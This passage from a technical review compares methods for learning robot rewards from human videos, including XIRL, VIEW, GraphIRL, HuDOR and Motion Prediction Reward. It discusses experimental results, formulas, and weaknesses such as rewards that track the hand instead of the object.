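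In simulation, RLV learned to push an object and open a drawer with about half as many samples as ordinary reinforcement learning. Schmeckpeper and colleagues could not test it on a real robot because of the pandemic.

Zakka and colleagues tested XIRL on a simulated Sawyer arm that had to push a puck to within three centimetres of a target. They trained one encoder on five simulated demonstrations and another solely on the real human videos. They report that XIRL made learning more efficient than either RLV or the simulator's sparse reward alone. The encoder trained on human video had never seen a robot, and by the method's definition its goal also came from human videos, but its reward was evidently still of some use for a robot arm in a simulated scene.

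The comparison with RLV is less reliable. Zakka and colleagues copied RLV's results from the earlier paper, which used a different implementation of the learning algorithm. When the policy received exact positions in that paper's pushing test, the recordings came from a simulated robot. Schmeckpeper and colleagues used human videos only in a harder version, where the policy had to work from images. XIRL's test combined human videos with exact positions, so neither version is directly comparable.

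RLV doesn't require people to pair human frames with matching robot frames, though Zakka and colleagues also cite such a requirement as a reason XIRL is an improvement. Schmeckpeper and colleagues later corrected their RLV paper to explain that a bug had led them to say they had used paired data, and that all of their original experiments had run without it.

It's also unclear whether the robot learned from XIRL's reward alone. The description of the method excludes the simulator's reward, but the text on this experiment contrasts XIRL with using "solely the environment reward", and Kumar and colleagues list XIRL among methods that also use the environment reward. This matters because HOLD failed a similar task without the sparse reward.

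Alignment across bodies can't explain the success of the encoder trained only on human video, because its training data contained only one kind of body. As in the first column of the cup table, an encoder could satisfy the loss equally well by tracking the human hand or the cup. The reward may have transferred because the puck was easy to see, or because the arm moved much as the human hand had. Zakka and colleagues imply that the people in these videos constrained their movements to mimic the robot. If so, even a reward that followed motion could have guided the arm to the right area.

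A better experiment would compare adding a few robot videos to the human ones with adding the same number of extra human videos. If XIRL's explanation is right, the robot videos should help more. Zakka and colleagues did not report this comparison, and they did not train a policy on a physical robot.

### Ski gloves, tongs and a missed cup

For a test with real objects, Zakka and colleagues filmed X-REAL, a set of 93 videos in which people move five pens into one cup and then into another. Its nine "embodiments" include a bare hand, two fingers, ski gloves, lobster-claw costume hands, kitchen tongs, tweezers and a reacher-grabber. A hand with all five fingers is fastest, averaging about 11 seconds, while a pair of clamps averages about 38. A person operates every tool, so the set contains no robot.

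XIRL trained the encoder on all nine and plotted its reward for a few new videos. In a failed grabber trial, the tool begins much as in a successful one but drops the pens outside the second cup, and the final reward is low. This comes close to testing whether the reward tracks only the tool's motion, and it suggests that the reward depends at least partly on the pens. In a failed trial with a bare hand, the pens stay in the first cup and the reward ends at about half its value in a successful trial. This is weaker evidence, since the hand may also have stopped halfway.

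Another plot shows the simulated arm colliding with a drawer instead of opening it. The true reward stays at zero, but XIRL, trained on human demonstrations, gives some reward for moving towards the drawer. Zakka and colleagues count this as an advantage, and it would help a robot that had not yet found the drawer, but it could also teach a robot to stop there without opening it. The plots cover only a handful of trials and don't show whether a policy trained on X-REAL's reward would learn to exploit it.

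### When some of the demonstrations fail

People fumble and give up, so a large collection of video will contain failures. In *Representation Alignment from Human Feedback for Cross-Embodiment Reward Learning from Mixed-Quality Demonstrations*, Mattson, Aribandi and Brown (2024) tested how failures affect XIRL on the sweeping task. They produced failures by adding random actions to expert policies, and used 200 training trajectories per agent, divided evenly by how many blocks reached the zone. They trained rewards on the gripper, the short stick and the long stick, and held out the medium stick.

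XIRL trained on successful demonstrations taught the medium stick to push in all three blocks, and did better than the true reward. When XIRL was trained on the mixed set, performance collapsed, and the agent couldn't bring even one block close to the zone. The researchers attribute the collapse to the alignment, which treats the last frame of a failure as equivalent to the last frame of a success. The reward rose sharply on a failed trajectory, which is consistent with this explanation. Averaging unfinished final frames into the goal can't explain the collapse, because the researchers had supplied verified images of the finished task for the goal.

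They tried three ways of using human feedback. In X-RLHF, the feedback consists of choices between pairs of trajectories. A network $\hat r$ scores each frame, and the probability that a person prefers trajectory $A$ to trajectory $B$ is

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{R_A}}{e^{R_A}+e^{R_B}},$$

where $R_A$ and $R_B$ are the sums of the frame scores. Training raises the probability of the choices that people made.

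This can correct the fault that XIRL's loss makes worse. Suppose $A$ is a real lift and $B$ is the same movement without the cup. A reward that tracks the arm gives both the same total, so the probability stays at 0.5 and the loss at 0.69. A reward based on the cup, with frame scores of 0, 0.5 and 1, gives totals of 1.5 and 0. The probability then rises to about 0.82 and the loss falls to about 0.20.

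XIRL-Buckets keeps temporal cycle-consistency but first sorts the trajectories by quality into 18 groups of 32 and aligns only trajectories from the same group, so a failure no longer has to match a success. But within a group of empty lifts, the arm is still the only thing that moves, so the loss still favours an encoder that records the arm.

XTriplets uses rankings of three trajectories, an idea from *What Matters to You?* (2023). That paper reports rewards that transfer from videos of one robot arm, a Franka, to videos of another, a Kuka. Mattson and colleagues replaced its distance measure with straight-line distance, so the poor result for XTriplets may not apply to the original method.

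The table compares the rewards on 400 unseen medium-stick trajectories of mixed quality. Both ranking measures compare each trajectory's total reward with its true total. The last column summarises how well a medium-stick policy learned from each reward.

| Reward | Kendall's coefficient | Pairs in the right order | Policy learned from the reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| XIRL, successful demonstrations only | 0.78 | 84% | Best, above the true reward |
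| X-RLHF | 0.80 | 85% | Good, but below XIRL on successes |
| XIRL-Buckets | 0.52 | 71% | Slightly below X-RLHF |
| XIRL, mixed demonstrations | 0.61 | 75% | Almost no progress |
| Goal classifier | 0.61 | 76% | Poor |
| XTriplets | 0.44 | 67% | Poor |

X-RLHF and XIRL-Buckets recovered much of the lost performance, though neither matched XIRL trained only on successes. X-RLHF learned a reward that jumps when blocks enter the zone and gives little guidance in between. The resulting policies pushed as many blocks as they could into the zone at once, and the reward gave them little incentive to return for a third block.

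The coefficients again do not predict which reward will train a successful policy. XIRL on mixed data ranks whole trajectories better than XIRL-Buckets does, but the policy trained with its reward fails. Mattson and colleagues suggest that a reward can order most trajectories correctly and still assign wrong values to a small but critical set of states.

The researchers generated all the feedback from the true reward instead of collecting it from people, so the 5,000 choices for X-RLHF and the roughly 600 ratings for XIRL-Buckets contain none of the mistakes human judges would make. XTriplets had 128,000 rankings and still did badly, so more feedback doesn't guarantee a better reward. The held-out agent was the medium stick, which is probably the easiest of the four to predict from the others. The study shows that comparisons of quality can repair XIRL in a simple simulation, but it doesn't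 test whether they would stop a reward from following a real hand.

### Recent tests on real robots

Nobody appears to have published a 2025 or 2026 test of XIRL itself with real human hands and robot grippers. *GenFlowRL* (2025) used a similar setup, but its reward compares the motion of objects and doesn't align stages. It recorded five human-hand demonstrations for each of four tasks, including pouring and folding. It then ran a real xArm7 robot through movements planned to match each demonstration, and found that the reward rose steadily. The robot didn't learn from the reward in this test, and the test doesn't show how the reward would respond to a missed grasp, because the movements were planned to match the demonstrations.

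*Reinforcement Learning from Cross-domain Videos with Video Prediction Model* (2026) translates images of a learning agent into the style of the expert videos, then gives a higher reward when a video-prediction model assigns the result a higher likelihood. In simulation, agents learned from this reward despite differences in colour and body. On recorded observations from a real robot, the reward correlated well with the true task reward. The paper leaves reinforcement learning on a physical robot to future work, as Zakka and colleagues did five years earlier.

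## Rewarding the movement of objects and tracked points: VIEW and later methods

XIRL's encoder takes in the whole image, so the arm can still affect the reward if its appearance or position helps order the frames. Another group of methods computes the reward from the object's measured motion. In the cup example, such a reward follows the cup's height by construction, with $\gamma = 1$ and $\alpha = \beta = 0$. No network has to learn to ignore the hand, but software still has to find the cup in the image, often while fingers or a gripper cover part of it.

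### VIEW: the distance between two object paths

VIEW, a system by Jonnavittula and colleagues, learns from one human video recorded by a fixed depth camera in the robot's workspace. It uses the hand to identify the target object. The 100 Days of Hands detector marks the hand in each frame and estimates whether it is touching anything. In the frames with contact, VIEW runs an object detector on boxes of several sizes around the hand and counts the objects it recognises. It chooses the object with the highest count as the target. A bottle that the hand passes is counted a few times, but the mug that the person carries should be counted far more often.

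VIEW then locates the target in the human video and in the robot's video. If $p_t^h$ and $p_t^r$ are its positions in the two videos at waypoint $t$, the reward is

$$r_t = -\lVert p_t^r - p_t^h \rVert.$$

The waypoints are the few moments that define the path, such as the grasp and the release. A compression algorithm often reduces more than 300 recorded points to three or four. The positions are in pixels, which avoids errors from converting them to three dimensions. If the robot moves the kettle instead of the mug, the reward doesn't increase, so Jonnavittula and colleagues' objection to WHIRL about wrong objects doesn't apply here.

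This reward gives poor guidance until the robot has hold of the object. Suppose the person moves a cup 40 pixels to the left. An attempt that never touches the cup ends with a reward of −40. An attempt that bumps the cup 10 pixels to the right ends with −50, although the gripper came much closer to a grasp. VIEW therefore uses the size of the change in reward and ignores its direction. Let $R_0$ be the reward from simply replaying the human's path, and $R_i$ the reward from trying grasp position $i$. Then

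$$\sigma_i = \frac{|R_i - R_0|}{\max_j |R_j - R_0|},$$

and VIEW chooses a position to refine with probability proportional to $e^{c\sigma_i}$, where $c$ is a constant. If the replay missed the cup and a third attempt drags it 20 pixels to the left, the values of $\sigma$ are 0 for no contact, 0.5 for the bump and 1 for the drag. With $c = 2$, the probabilities are about 9%, 24% and 67%. Once the robot can hold the object, any change in how it moves the object also changes the reward, and a standard optimiser can correct the rest of the path.

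### Results on a real arm, and what they compare

Jonnavittula and colleagues tested VIEW on 13 human videos, with three trials for each. Nine videos showed a person pushing, picking up or moving an object on an otherwise empty table, and four showed a person moving an object surrounded by clutter. Replaying the path of the human hand never worked, because it typically missed the grasp by 10 to 15 centimetres. According to the paper's conclusion, after practice VIEW succeeded in over 80% of the uncluttered trials and 100% of the cluttered ones, and learned each task in under 30 minutes. The results section gives the success rate with clutter as "almost 100%", but a single failure in those 12 trials would lower it to 92%.

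The comparisons mostly test VIEW's search. The reimplemented WHIRL and a version of VIEW with a simpler search both used VIEW's object reward. Both succeeded in less than half of the cluttered trials, even with up to 100 attempts per trial, so an accurate object reward was not enough to teach the task. The robot experiments don't pair VIEW's search with an image-based reward, so they don't measure how much the object reward contributed.

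The reward also requires the camera to stay in the same place for the human and the robot, and the object to start where it did in the video. An object's centre doesn't move when the object turns about that centre, and VIEW's paths contain no orientation, so VIEW can't learn to pour. VIEW also depends on its object detector, which the researchers fine-tuned on 21 objects, including the seven in their tests.

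The arm can also affect the reward through the detector. If a gripper hides the right third of a mug that is 60 pixels wide, and the detector boxes only the visible part, the measured centre shifts by 10 pixels even though the mug hasn't moved. This error depends on the gripper's pose, like the traces that inpainting left in the WHIRL reproduction, but it is easier to bound because the shift can't exceed half the mug's width as long as the detector boxes the right object.

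### GraphIRL: boxes and the distances between them

Kumar and colleagues kept XIRL's way of aligning stages but replaced the image with a graph of boxes. In their method, GraphIRL, each box $o_i$ around an object or an end-effector becomes a short list of numbers: the coordinates of two corners and the distances to the centres of the other boxes. For $m$ boxes, the embedding is

$$\psi = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i}\phi_{\text{agg}}\Big(\phi_{\text{s}}(o_i) + \sum_{j \neq i}\phi_{\text{in}}(o_i, o_j)\Big).$$

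One small network, $\phi_{\text{s}}$, encodes a box by itself, a second, $\phi_{\text{in}}$, encodes a pair of boxes, and a third, $\phi_{\text{agg}}$, combines the results. Training uses temporal cycle-consistency, and the reward is again based on the squared distance to an average goal.

Boxes don't record the color or texture of the hand, gripper or background, so $\beta$ should be close to zero, though a spread hand and a narrow gripper still produce boxes of different widths. The end-effector's position remains in the input, so $\alpha$ can be larger. The network has to learn from the videos that the distance between a cube and its target matters more than the hand's position.

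Kumar and colleagues trained rewards on 162 to 256 human videos per task, with varied objects and goal markers. They then used each reward to train a simulated xArm, with no success signal from the simulator, and ran the resulting policies on a real arm. The table gives the number of successes in 15 real trials.

| Task | XIRL | Hand-designed reward | GraphIRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a red disc | 4 | 14 | 13 |
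| Push a cube to a goal | 4 | 7 | 9 |
| Put a peg in a box | 1 | 9 | 8 |

The differences between GraphIRL and the hand-designed reward are one or two trials and could be chance, but GraphIRL's lead over XIRL is too large for chance to explain. The robot learned in simulation, however, so GraphIRL's reward was not used to guide practice on a physical arm.

In the simulated pushing task, GraphIRL succeeded in 83.2% of episodes and XIRL in 18.7%. Replacing the graph network with a plain one that received all the boxes as a single list lowered success from 80.4% to 61% after the same amount of training. Most of the lead over XIRL therefore seems to come from using boxes instead of pixels. The lead can't be attributed to the hand's appearance alone, because the objects, markers and backgrounds in the human videos also looked different from those in the simulator.

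The look of the rest of the scene can matter a great deal, as an experiment without human hands shows. Kumar and colleagues trained rewards in the original X-MAGICAL sweeping task, then varied the look of the scene where the agent learned. With the long stick, GraphIRL reached a success rate of 0.99 and XIRL reached 0.56. With the gripper, GraphIRL reached 0.58 and XIRL reached 0.35.

The researchers also plotted the rewards for a failed push in which the cube made no progress towards the goal. GraphIRL's reward showed no progress, while XIRL and another image-based reward showed some. This is close to the test needed to check for the hand shortcut, but the plot covers only one episode.

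### HuDOR: following points on the object

A box can't describe how a lid opens or a sheet bends. *Bridging the Human to Robot Dexterity Gap through Object-Oriented Rewards* (Guzey, Dai and colleagues, 2024) tracks points on the object's surface instead. Its method, HuDOR, teaches a four-fingered robot hand from one human video and the person's fingertip movements, which a virtual-reality headset records during the demonstration. The robot replays the fingertip path and learns corrections to it by trial and error.

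A segmentation network finds the object from a text prompt such as "green music box", and a point tracker follows $N$ points on it. With $p_i^t$ for the position of point $i$ in frame $t$, the average displacement is

$$\delta^t = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(p_i^t - p_i^1\right),$$

and the reward is the negative distance between the robot's $\delta^t$ and the human's. Because it compares displacements, the reward doesn't require the object to start in exactly the same place, as VIEW's does.

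An average displacement also misses rotation about the centre. For the music box, Guzey and colleagues added the average cross product of each point's current and initial offsets from the centre. If a point at distance $r$ from the centre turns by an angle $\theta$ in the image plane, its cross product has magnitude $r^2\sin\theta$. This grows up to 90 degrees and then shrinks, so turns of 60 and 120 degrees give the same value. The term is adequate for small turns but would be ambiguous for larger ones, such as unscrewing a jar lid.

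As a control, HuDOR replaced its reward with an image-based one and kept the robot and tasks the same. This reward embeds frames from the human and robot videos with a network trained on photographs, then scores how closely the two sets of frames can be matched. It did about as well as HuDOR's own reward at sliding a sheet of paper, which fills much of the picture. It failed at opening the music box, where the camera had to be close and the hand was prominent. With its own reward, HuDOR opened the box in 6 of 10 trials.

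Guzey and colleagues attribute the failure to the visual difference between the human and robot hands. The contrast between the two tasks supports this explanation, though the tasks also differ in difficulty. The image network was not trained on human video, so the result applies to generic image comparison, not to learned progress rewards such as VIP or XIRL.

A third reward applied the same matching procedure to the tracked points and gave inconsistent scores. The tracker picks its points separately in each video, so point 5 may lie on the lid in one and on the base in the other. Averaging over the points avoids this problem.

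### Why Verghese and Atkeson reject temporal distance

VIEW and HuDOR compare two paths in the same camera view, so both need a person to perform the task in the robot's own workspace. They can't use the thousands of hours of video from other people's kitchens. Verghese and Atkeson designed Motion Prediction Reward (MPR) for that footage.

Besides their complaint about pauses, they object that a temporal-distance network learns its values only from human images, so the change in appearance can bias those values in unexpected ways when the network is used on a robot. Because the human videos contain few failures, the network can also reward an attempt that looks like the videos but has no effect.

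MPR learns only how the object should move next. Its predictor $F$ estimates the positions of a set of points in the following frame:

$$P_{t+1} = F(o_t, P_t, t/T),$$

where $o_t$ is the image, $P_t$ the current positions and $t/T$ the fraction of the clip that has passed. For each task, Verghese and Atkeson trained a predictor on Ego4D and Epic-Kitchens clips with matching labels. Existing networks found the relevant objects and tracked the points. To correct for the movement of the head-mounted camera, the researchers subtracted the average motion of the background from the motion of the object.

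After each robot episode, the system compares the predicted movement $u_i$ of every object point with its observed movement $v_i$:

$$r_t = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\max\left(\frac{u_i \cdot v_i}{\lVert u_i\rVert\,\lVert v_i\rVert},\, 0\right).$$

The published formula uses a sum instead of an average, but the paper gives the reward a range of 0 to 1, which implies an average. A microwave door that moves exactly in the predicted direction scores 1, one that moves at 60 degrees to it scores 0.5, and one that moves the wrong way or stays still scores 0. Reinforcement learning then uses these rewards and the robot's own experience to estimate the long-term value of each state.

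A pause in a human clip no longer lowers the value of everything before it, though it can still have a small effect through $t/T$. If a person grips a handle at frame 40 of a 100-frame clip, the predictor receives $t/T = 0.4$. If the person later pauses for 100 frames, the clip is 200 frames long and the predictor receives 0.2 for the same moment.

### Can the hand still affect the prediction?

The image $o_t$ shows the whole scene, including the hand or gripper, so the look of a hand can influence what MPR predicts. But an object that stays still earns no reward. When a gripper rises without the cup, every $v_i$ is zero, so the reward is zero whatever MPR predicts. The remaining risk is that MPR gives too little reward when a gripper does lift the cup, because a predictor that has seen only hands might predict the wrong direction. In 50 successful simulated episodes of opening a microwave,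 MPR's average reward closely followed a hand-written reward based on the true state, so this problem was probably small in that task.

Verghese and Atkeson report that MPR gave no reward to the missed microwave grasp that VIP had rewarded. This follows from the formula as long as the tracking is correct. If a tracked point jumped from the door to the passing gripper, MPR would count the arm's motion as the door's. An evaluator could check for this error by moving an empty gripper in front of a closed door.

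The reward had a different fault in early tests. Completing a task ended the episode, so the robot learned to keep handling the object to collect more reward. At 0.8 points per step, for example, finishing in 20 steps earns 16 points, while taking 50 steps earns 40. Drawing out the task is easy because the formula ignores the size of a movement, so opening a door slowly scores as much per step as opening it quickly. The researchers subtracted 1 from every reward, which changes the totals in this example to −4 and −10, so finishing early scores higher.

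### MPR against VIP on a real robot

For each of three tasks, Verghese and Atkeson trained a policy to imitate 10 demonstrations, then let the robot practise for 100 episodes, which took an hour to an hour and a half. The table shows the average success and standard deviation across three runs, each with 20 test episodes.

| Task | Before practice | After practice with VIP | After practice with MPR |
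|---|---|---|---|
| Open a microwave | 45% | 23.3% ± 32.1 | 76.7% ± 20.8 |
| Fold a cloth | 45% | 8.3% ± 14.4 | 73.3% ± 7.6 |
| Wipe a counter | 40% | 21.7% ± 10.4 | 56.7% ± 12.6 |

There were only three runs per task, but MPR improved the policy on all three tasks, including one with a cloth that changes shape.

It is less certain that object motion explains the difference, because MPR also had a separate predictor for each task, trained on clips of that task, while VIP is a general encoder that receives a goal image. The most direct evidence is a simulated test in which the researchers removed the object masks and predicted the motion of every point in the scene. The reward became noisier and the robot learned more slowly. But without masks they also couldn't correct for camera movement in the human clips, which could also have made the results worse.

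VIP also did better when the robot had more practice. In simulation, where the robot had 300,000 steps compared with about 15,000 on the real arm, VIP matched MPR at opening a cabinet, though not at opening the microwave. The robot learned the simulated microwave task better with RoboReward's larger model, which gives one score at the end of an episode, than with a plain success signal, but worse than with VIP, MPR or the hand-written reward.

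### Rewarding a robot hand for moving like a person

Singh, Abbeel and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Sensorimotor Control by Imitating Predictive Models of Human Motion*, reward exactly what the other methods try to exclude. They trained a network on 1,000 recordings of people handling objects. It takes recent fingertip positions and a point cloud of the objects, and predicts where the fingertips will be next. While a simulated robot practises, the network receives the robot's own fingertip positions $k_t$, and the robot is rewarded for following the prediction $\hat{k}_{t+1}$:

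$$r = -\lVert \hat{k}_{t+1} - k_{t+1}\rVert^2 + \lambda\, r_{\text{task}}.$$

For lifting, the task reward $r_{\text{task}}$ pays only when the object is more than 10 centimetres above the table and moving towards its target.

The robot failed to learn from the task reward alone, but with the tracking term it did about as well as with a carefully engineered reward on picking up objects, picking them out of clutter and opening a drawer. It did slightly worse on throwing an object into a container, which the human recordings don't include. In clutter it learned faster than with the engineered reward, because the predictor already led the fingers to the right object. The same predictor worked for three robot hands in the lifting task.

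Here the hand's motion can serve as a signal because positive reward depends on the object. The tracking term is never above zero, so a robot that copies a person perfectly but leaves the object behind earns 0, while one that also lifts the object earns more. Singh and colleagues don't test the tracking term alone in their main experiments. It might fail, as HOLD did on the puck task without a sparse reward.

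The prediction also depends on where the object is. If the fingers close on nothing, the point cloud still shows the object on the table, and a good predictor should predict that the fingers will return to it. A reward for following a fixed human path would lead the empty hand upwards. This advantage requires the predictor to have learned what people do after a miss, which may be difficult because people seldom miss.

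The robot's shape also matters. Singh and colleagues limit their method to human-like hands because they assume that robot and human fingertips follow similar paths. That assumption is not always safe, since *ImMimic* found that human-like robot hands did not necessarily move more like human hands than grippers did. If a two-fingered gripper has to approach a cup from above where a person would reach from the side, the tracking term penalises the only grasp that works. All of these tests took place in simulation.

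Rewarding hand motion is most useful before contact, when the object has not yet moved. After contact, the reward can use the object's movement, and continuing to reward hand motion mainly adds the risk of rewarding the robot for lifting an empty gripper. In a task such as GraphIRL's reaching test, the goal is the end-effector's position itself, so the robot cannot earn a reward for that position without doing the task.

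### What object-only rewards miss

Until the robot touches something, an object-only reward is the same however the robot moves, so the systems above use other information to guide it to the object. VIEW starts from the path of the human hand and searches around it. HuDOR replays the motion of the human fingertips. MPR improves a policy that already succeeds in 40% to 45% of attempts. A robot that started MPR from scratch would receive −1 at every step until it happened to move the microwave. The reported success rates therefore reflect the combined effect of the reward and this guidance.

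Tasks with little visible motion are also difficult. Ag2Manip never learned to press a button that looked almost the same after it was pressed, and tracked points would help only if the button moved far enough to measure. Verghese and Atkeson discard training frames in which no point moves by at least half a pixel, so their training data could omit a slow press filmed by a steady camera.

Holding an object still is especially hard to reward with MPR, because a point that doesn't move has no direction to compare. HuDOR compares positions over time, so it can reward a robot for keeping a piece of bread in the air, which was one of its four tasks.

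In other tasks the tracked object is only a tool. A person wipes a counter to remove coffee grounds, but the towel is much easier to track. If the reward depends only on the towel's path, a robot that moves the towel along the right path a centimetre above the counter earns full credit without removing any grounds. The towel then has the same role as the hand in the cup example. MPR's smallest improvement was on wiping, although Verghese and Atkeson attribute this to an unreliable starting policy. They suggest combining MPR with a model such as RoboReward that evaluates success at the end of an episode, which could detect leftover grounds if they are visible to the camera.
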